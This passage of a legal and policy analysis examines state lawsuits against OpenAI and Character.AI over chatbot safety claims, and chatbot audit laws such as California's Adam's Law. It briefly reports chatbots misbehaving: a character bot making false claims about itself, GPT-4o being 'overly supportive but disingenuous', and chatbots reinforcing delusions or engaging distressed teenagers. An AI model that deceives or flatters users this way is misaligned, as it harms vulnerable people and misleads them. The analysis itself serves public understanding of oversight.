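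Character.AI has answered criticism mainly by pointing to its new protections. It barred minors from open-ended chats about six weeks before Kentucky sued. The ban supports its case that the product is safer now, but doesn't show that its earlier marketing was true. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behavior, but he was also testing the later product.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on Kentucky's allegations as of December 7. Character.AI's bankruptcy may affect the outcome more than the company's defense does. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, but a state can usually go on enforcing its consumer laws. If the state wins a money penalty, however, it has to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

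Pennsylvania's case differs from the others because the false claim came from the chatbot "Emilie", not an advertisement. If the state wins, a company could be liable for claims its product makes about itself, even if the company's marketing was careful. Character.AI responds that its characters are fictional and every chat carries a disclaimer.

### Florida's complaint

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and its suit also names Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices by OpenAI and Altman, and the rest include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. A practice can be unfair without a false statement. Under the FTC's version of the unfairness test, which FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* summarizes, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers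 can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

The table shows the main statements that Florida calls false and the evidence it offers.

| Statement | Florida's evidence | Weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | *Fake Friend*, Adam Raine's messages, surveys of teenagers | Much of it concerns GPT-4o or chatbots in general |
| ChatGPT can do complex tasks reliably | A study that found errors in about 45% of AI answers about news; invented legal cases | The 45% covers several chatbots, and only news |
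| OpenAI tests its models adequately | One week of safety testing for GPT-4o instead of months, according to press reports | It says little about how OpenAI tested later models |
| Safety is core to OpenAI's mission | Former employees' criticism; safety teams that OpenAI closed | Much of it concerns long-term risks from advanced AI |
| ChatGPT has human qualities | It says "I" and uses emotional language | Many adults know they are talking to a machine |

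The first statement is probably Florida's best target. "Helps" is a weak word, but "by default" suggests that a teenager gets protection without anyone switching it on. Florida would still have to show that the statement was misleading when OpenAI published it, and the state's most disturbing evidence comes from 2025, when ChatGPT ran on a different model and had fewer protections for teenagers.

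Florida also overstates parts of its case. It alleges that ChatGPT cannot inform parents about their children's conversations, but acknowledges two paragraphs later that parents with linked accounts can receive alerts. It also alleges that ChatGPT never refused to take part in Adam Raine's discussions of suicide, while OpenAI says ChatGPT refused repeatedly. A judge who read the transcripts could find many of ChatGPT's replies terrible and still find the allegation that it never refused untrue.

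The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and in Florida a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. How a court counts violations could matter more than the $10,000 limit. The maximum would be $10 billion if the court counted each of a million Florida users as a violation, but $100,000 if it counted ten advertisements.

In September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. This goes far beyond the usual remedy for a false advertisement, which is to stop or correct the claim. To win these restrictions, the state would probably have to rely on its claims that the product itself is dangerous.

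### Eight states, then Texas

On October 14, attorneys general in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states say that OpenAI created a false impression of safety through its nonprofit origins, its age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and a broken pledge to devote computing power to safety research. They cite safeguards that users can easily get around, warnings from former employees and insufficient testing before releases.

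The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). As with Florida's request, the pause has little to do with whether a parent was misled about ChatGPT.

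Texas sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later. Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) reports that the state wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. Texas also alleges that OpenAI violated a state law on protecting children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026).

Ten states have accused OpenAI of similar deception, but courts will need better evidence than that number, because the states didn't reach their conclusion through ten separate investigations. The eight October 14 complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and Texas repeats some of Florida's phrases word for word, including "a web of deceit". The politics are also a reason for some caution. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken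 Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, who backed his campaign, competes with OpenAI.

OpenAI responded to the eight states by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It cited its parental controls, break reminders and model protections for teenagers, and said it wanted rules for the whole industry. Having these features is relevant, especially because OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens after Florida sued, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI described the product as safer than it was. "Industry-leading" is close to the kind of praise that deception law exempts.

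### What the FTC has done

The FTC hasn't brought a comparable case against a major chatbot developer, but in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It wanted to learn "what steps, if any, companies have taken" to evaluate the chatbots' safety (quoted in Calvert (2026), *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

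In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to concern about the risks of the most advanced models, so they may produce little information about how chatbots treat distressed teenagers.

A coalition of state attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI and served it with a subpoena in June 2026, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. A subpoena can be very useful in a deception case because it can reveal what tests a company ran before making a claim.

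### How the private suits differ

Families who sue want compensation for a death or injury, so their cases rest mainly on defective design and negligence. In a design case, they try to show that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. In a negligence case, they argue that the company didn't take reasonable care. A family could win either kind of case without identifying a false advertisement, but unlike a state seeking penalties for deception, it has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

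The settlements that Character.AI reached with families in January 2026 left the main legal questions unanswered, because a settlement creates no precedent for later cases. Google and Character.AI's founders were also defendants. In a joint statement with the families' lawyers, Character.AI said it had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers. Families may have good reasons to settle, including privacy and the strain of a trial.

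The California suits against OpenAI could settle more of the law. Many are now in a joint proceeding, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which lets one judge manage similar cases together. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen suits with other lawyers, filed four more on October 14 and expected them to join the proceeding. The families could share evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, and an early ruling on whether ChatGPT is a "product" would affect many cases.

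### Free speech

Chatbot companies argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. In Megan Garcia's suit, Character.AI compared itself to Ozzy Osbourne, whom parents had sued in the 1980s after their son listened to his song "Suicide Solution" and died. Judge Anne Conway let the main claims go ahead in May 2025. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and described it as "words strung together by an LLM", according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

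Her ruling was an early decision by a single trial judge, and the settlement ended the case before a higher court could review it. Calvert thinks the First Amendment does protect chatbot output. If he is right, many negligence claims would fail unless the plaintiffs could meet the very demanding test for incitement to violence.

Deception suits avoid much of this argument because they punish the company for what it said about its product, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. OpenAI could still argue that a system card is a scientific publication, not an advertisement. That would be more convincing for a technical appendix than for a percentage in a press release. The states would face a harder free-speech argument if, like Texas, they asked a court to control ChatGPT's answers.

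### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which protects social networks from most suits over their users' posts. But a chatbot's developer supplies the model that writes the reply, so it is much harder to argue that someone else provided the words. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected the Section 230 defense for chatbots. Character.AI might have a slightly better argument than OpenAI, because its users write the descriptions of many characters.

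Section 230 is an even weaker defense against a suit over the company's own promises. Families sued Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies, alleging that it never did. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred their claims that the app's design was defective, but let them sue over the promise. The case involved messages between people, so it isn't a perfect guide to chatbots, but it suggests that a company could be liable for a false safety claim even where Section 230 protects the product itself.

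### Causation and terms of use

Companies dispute causation in nearly every suit over a death, and OpenAI's answer in the Raine case cites Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. A state can avoid having to prove causation if it seeks only penalties for deceptive marketing. Florida has asked for much more, and its negligence and fraud counts will require it to connect OpenAI's conduct to actual harm. The fraud count also alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims when they chose ChatGPT.

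A radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT produced false information about him. He lost partly because OpenAI had warned users in its terms of use and disclaimers that ChatGPT's output could be wrong, ABA Journal reports. A clear warning can change what a reasonable person believes, so it could also defeat a deception claim.

But the FTC has long held that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. A parent who saw "helps keep teens safe by default" wouldn't expect to find the exceptions in the terms of use. Florida adds that children have no realistic chance to negotiate those terms. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is an even weaker defense to a deception claim, because it restricts users and doesn't describe how well the safeguards work.

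### Would companies publish fewer numbers?

Deception law gives companies a reason to be vague. A lawyer reviewing a draft announcement can see that "65-80% fewer" might be false, while a statement like "we care deeply about safety" can hardly be false. Deleting the number removes a possible lawsuit and does little harm to the marketing, but it also removes the only part of the announcement that anyone could check.

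So far, though, the states have mostly attacked broad assurances. None of the five items in Florida's deception count refers to a failure rate or a percentage. Florida attacks one number elsewhere in its complaint, OpenAI's pledge to give a safety team 20% of its computing power. Citing a magazine investigation, the state alleges that the team got 1% or 2%. If those figures are right, the pledge would be far easier to prove false than a claim that a product is safe, and a cautious company could conclude that naming a figure was a mistake.

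Lawsuits may discourage companies from admitting problems more than from publishing numbers. Florida quotes OpenAI's own 2023 report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model could give advice on committing crimes, to show that the company knew about the danger. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that an update to GPT-4o had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". When Iowa's attorney general announced her suit, she quoted Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Companies should answer for dangers they knew about and ignored, but if every failure they publish is used against them in court, their lawyers will want them to publish fewer.

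Silence also carries legal risk, because an omission can be deceptive. Several of Florida's counts accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users. A company that advertised its protections for teenagers while hiding their high failure rate would struggle to defend itself if a state later obtained its test results. It would be safer to publish the rate or stop advertising the protections.

The company could also avoid running the test. The duty to have evidence prevents this only if the company makes an objective claim. If it uses only praise that nobody can measure, it may not need evidence, and there will be no bad test result for a state to find. A family could still sue the company for negligence for not testing, but they would have to prove that the test would have made a difference.

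Courts could reduce this incentive by treating figures that were carefully produced differently from careless ones. Readers have much less reason to complain that a developer misled them if it publishes its method, the version it tested, the starting failure rate and the main limitations. Lawmakers could go further and protect figures published in good faith. Since 1995, American securities law has given similar protection to companies' financial forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings. The protection should exclude a company that hid its worse results, or it would mainly encourage longer disclaimers.

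Companies have shown little sign yet of withdrawing their test results. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, three months after Florida sued. But its main 2026 posts on mental health left out the weekly estimate of users in distress, perhaps for legal, technical or public relations reasons.

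## Which laws require chatbot developers to submit to outside checks?

If a company makes no measurable claims, deception law gives it no reason to produce evidence. Legislators can require that evidence directly, but few have. Most chatbot laws require companies to have safeguards but let them judge whether the safeguards work. The main exceptions are a California law that requires audits by 2029 and European rules that cover only the largest online services.

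### Four kinds of duty

The weakest duty is to have a protocol for handling situations such as a user mentioning suicide. A stronger law also requires the company to publish the protocol, so that outsiders can compare it with what the chatbot does. A duty to report figures to an authority is stronger still, because the authority can question odd numbers. The strongest duty is to let an outside auditor check the company's work.

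The table shows the strongest duty in each of the main laws.

| Law | In effect | Strongest duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | November 5, 2025 | Have a protocol | No publication, figures or audit |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Report figures, from July 1, 2027 | Counts only crisis referrals |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | January 1, 2027; most duties from July 1, 2027 | Outside audit, by January 1, 2029 | Smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
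| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | Report serious incidents | Covers only the most powerful models |
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully since February 2024 | Outside audit every year | Covers only very large services that the Commission designates |
| UK Online Safety Act | Main duties from March 2025 | Outside report, if Ofcom orders one | Misses many one-to-one chatbots |
| Australia's industry codes | March 9, 2026, for companion chatbots | Answer the regulator's questions | No routine audit |

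New York's law requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also regularly remind users that the chatbot isn't human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. But a company doesn't have to show anyone how often its protocol works, so the attorney general would probably learn of a failure from a family or a reporter.

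### California's first chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and requires them to publish the details. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, and the office will post the data online.

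The number of referrals a company reports will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's count of the hotlines it showed to teenagers. A company that reports 2 million might have reached nearly everyone who needed a referral, or only half of them.

The final law omits two requirements from an earlier draft that would have produced much better evidence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of the bill required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot prompted them, and to undergo regular outside audits, with a published summary.

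SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. Two lawyers conclude in *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Such definitions are worth contesting because a product that falls outside them escapes all of the law's duties. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules.

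### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

The audit requirement returned in January 2026, when OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a ballot measure. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required independent child-safety audits, with the reports going to the state. But Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) notes that it left enforcement to the attorney general, whereas Common Sense Media's original measure would have let families sue.

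In March a coalition of child safety and civil society groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that it let companies write their own rules. The two sponsors paused the effort and then halted it before voters could decide, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

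Legislators built on that measure with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10. The law is commonly called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, a year after arguing against state regulation of AI. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes "intense negotiation" over the bill. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved.

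Adam's Law gives families a right to sue that the ballot measure lacked, but its audit requirements became weaker over the summer:

| | Draft of June 25, 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year, once the attorney general had written audit rules | By January 1, 2029, then every two years |
| Full report | Goes to the attorney general, who may share it with researchers | Stays with the company unless the attorney general asks for it "for cause" |
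| Public information | Yearly report by the attorney general | High-level summary on the company's website |

Forlini's source couldn't disclose which points were contentious, so the public can't tell whether any company asked for these changes. Some may have been made to save money. In May, the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *Companion chatbots* (2026) that the attorney general's yearly report would bring "major costs".

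### What the California audits will check

The final text, available from CalMatters (2026), defines the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems". Auditors may see whatever documentation they reasonably need, though the company can make them read it on its premises and can restrict their notes. Their report must describe the company's safeguards and the tests of whether those safeguards work.

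The text does not require auditors to test the chatbot themselves or entitle them to read real conversations. An audit could therefore confirm that OpenAI has and follows a procedure for alerting parents without revealing how many at-risk teenagers the procedure misses. An auditor might argue that conversation logs count as necessary documentation, but a company could easily disagree.

The auditors' independence will depend on another law, AB 1405. The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section. One bars financial ties between the auditor and the company and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other omits these rules and applies if AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 30, so the shorter version will presumably apply.

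AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It governs audits that other state laws require, according to an earlier analysis from the California Legislature, so it wouldn't by itself require anyone to be audited. A companion bill, SB 813, sets out how verification organizations can assess AI systems. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

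The audit requirement has large exemptions. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit before 2032. Character.AI would almost certainly have been exempt, even though its chatbots are at the center of some of the best-known cases. Companies that keep minors out, as Anthropic does, also need no audit, but they still have to check users' ages. Eichen and Leong report that under California's proposed rules, users can't simply declare their own age.

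Other parts of Adam's Law may do more for families than the audits. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, a child can chat for no more than two hours a day. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. That requirement could help families who now struggle to get chat logs.

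Under the final text, a company that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of self-harm can either alert a parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If it learns that serious self-harm has already happened, it must try to tell a parent. Some coverage suggested a stronger duty. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

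Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It removes SB 243's special protections for them, including the break reminder every three hours, apparently on January 1, 2027, but the replacements start six months later.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company failed to provide the required protections, but they cannot sue over a skipped audit.

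### Other states and Congress

Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026. It requires companies to estimate users' ages on any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong, and the attorney general published draft rules in August. Estimating users' ages helps decide who gets the protections, but it doesn't show whether those protections work.

No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out on November 30. The group wants Congress to require safety evaluations with public results. The best-known Senate bills rely mainly on measures other than audits. The GUARD Act, from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks, and the AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue developers over defective products.

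Congress could also weaken the state laws. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of the administration, reports in *How the AI Industry's Race To Dominance Has Harmed Children* (2026) that the White House published a framework in March 2026 encouraging Congress to make it harder for states to act against AI companies. In late September, while Newsom was still considering that year's bills, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale.

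### The FTC's warning about state laws

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems". The FTC warned that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal follows a December 2025 order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception.

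The FTC reasons that companies advertise their chatbots as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible. By this logic, a company that secretly steers its model toward another goal breaks an implied promise. It can avoid liability by disclosing that goal "clearly and conspicuously".

Keith Fentonmiller attacks this theory in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), objecting that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He says a company like Truthly, whose chatbot openly promotes its Catholic outlook but also promises the truth, could face a charge of deception even though it discloses its bias. He also recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because judging the slogan would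 have meant judging the news itself.

The free-speech objection is strong, though it could also threaten state laws that control what chatbots write. The objection about the lack of deceived consumers is weaker, because the FTC doesn't have to find any. But the FTC's theory depends on what a reasonable consumer expects, and few parents would feel deceived if a chatbot withheld accurate information about suicide methods from their child.

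Most of Adam's Law doesn't conflict with accuracy. Its limits on flattery and on chatbots that claim to be human should make answers more truthful, and an audit doesn't change answers. The warning is a greater threat to laws that affect what chatbots say about contested subjects. Even for those laws, a policy statement only describes how the FTC intends to apply the law, and a court could reject its reasoning. Cautious companies might still delay a safeguard while they wait for a court to decide.

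### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's AI Act bans AI that exploits people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, a rule due to apply from August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also accept outside evaluations in some circumstances, but the risks it specifies are mostly catastrophic, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

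The Digital Services Act has the stronger audit rule. Once the European Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the company must undergo an independent audit every year at its own expense. It must give the auditors access to data and premises and publish their report. If their opinion isn't fully positive, the company must also explain how it will respond.

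Lawmakers wrote these rules for social networks and search engines, so they don't fit chatbots well. X is a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold, but early in 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Even if it does, an audit of the search feature might not cover ChatGPT's private conversations.

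Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can order a report on a service from an outside expert and make the company pay for it. The Act covers services where users share content with one another, along with search engines and pornography sites, so Ofcom can investigate images that Grok posts on X. A chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography may fall outside the Act, although many of the conversations that worry parents are of this kind.

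In February 2026 the British government announced that it would apply the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. This would help with some of the worst replies, since encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain. It would do little about chatbots that reinforce delusions, because doing so usually isn't a crime.

Australia's codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 9, 2026. Providers of chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm content must check users' ages and keep that content from children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can also require companies to answer questions, which is useful, although the information still comes from the companies themselves. In October 2025, it ordered four companion chatbot providers, including Character.AI, to explain how they protect children.

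### Should audits be mandatory?

Supporters of outside checks often point to cars and toys. Toys are the better comparison for a mandatory audit, because American law requires children's products to be tested by a government-accepted laboratory before they go on sale. American carmakers certify their own cars, while regulators and an insurer-funded institute buy cars and crash-test them. Crash tests are therefore a better argument for public testing that a company can't control than for an audit it commissions.

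Supporters also argue that voluntary promises don't last. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It adds that a legal duty to assess risks would probably have caught the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens. That claim is less certain, since OpenAI was already testing how its models handle self-harm and might have passed the product under its own standard.

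Opponents reply that a chatbot can change every week, and the evidence supports them. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months, with at least six numbered versions in between, so a two-year certificate would mostly cover products that are no longer used. Adam's Law requires an extra audit before a substantial change, but only if the company's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests in April 2025, so it probably wouldn't have triggered an extra audit. Such frequent changes are a much better reason for smaller, more frequent checks than for having none.

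The lack of agreed measures is also a problem. Doctors agreed only moderately about which replies to simulated patients were concerning, so a company could pass or fail depending on which panel judged it. However, much of Adam's Law can be tested without settling that disagreement. A tester can check whether the app stops a 14-year-old from chatting for a third hour and whether a linked parent gets an alert.

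Cost is a much stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. The American Innovators Network told California's legislators that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 6% to 12% for one that takes in $5 million. A child safety audit might be cheaper, since the estimate is for companies making the most advanced models.

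But a small company's chatbot isn't necessarily safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may prefer companion apps with fewer safeguards. California's exemption lets many of those apps avoid audits until 2032. A state could instead run a short standard test on small companies' chatbots at public expense.

The most serious objection to California's version is that audits could become a formality. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but lets employers decide whether their tools are covered. When researchers from Cornell and other organizations checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell which. Europe's experience is more encouraging, because the first audits under the Digital Services Act included negative findings about large platforms.

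Adam's Law shares some weaknesses with New York City's law. The company hires the auditor, its own risk assessment determines whether a change needs an extra audit, and the public sees only a summary. Auditors who mostly read documents could approve a well-written protocol that fails in practice. This mistake would be much harder to make if they had to send disclosures from test accounts that the company can't identify.
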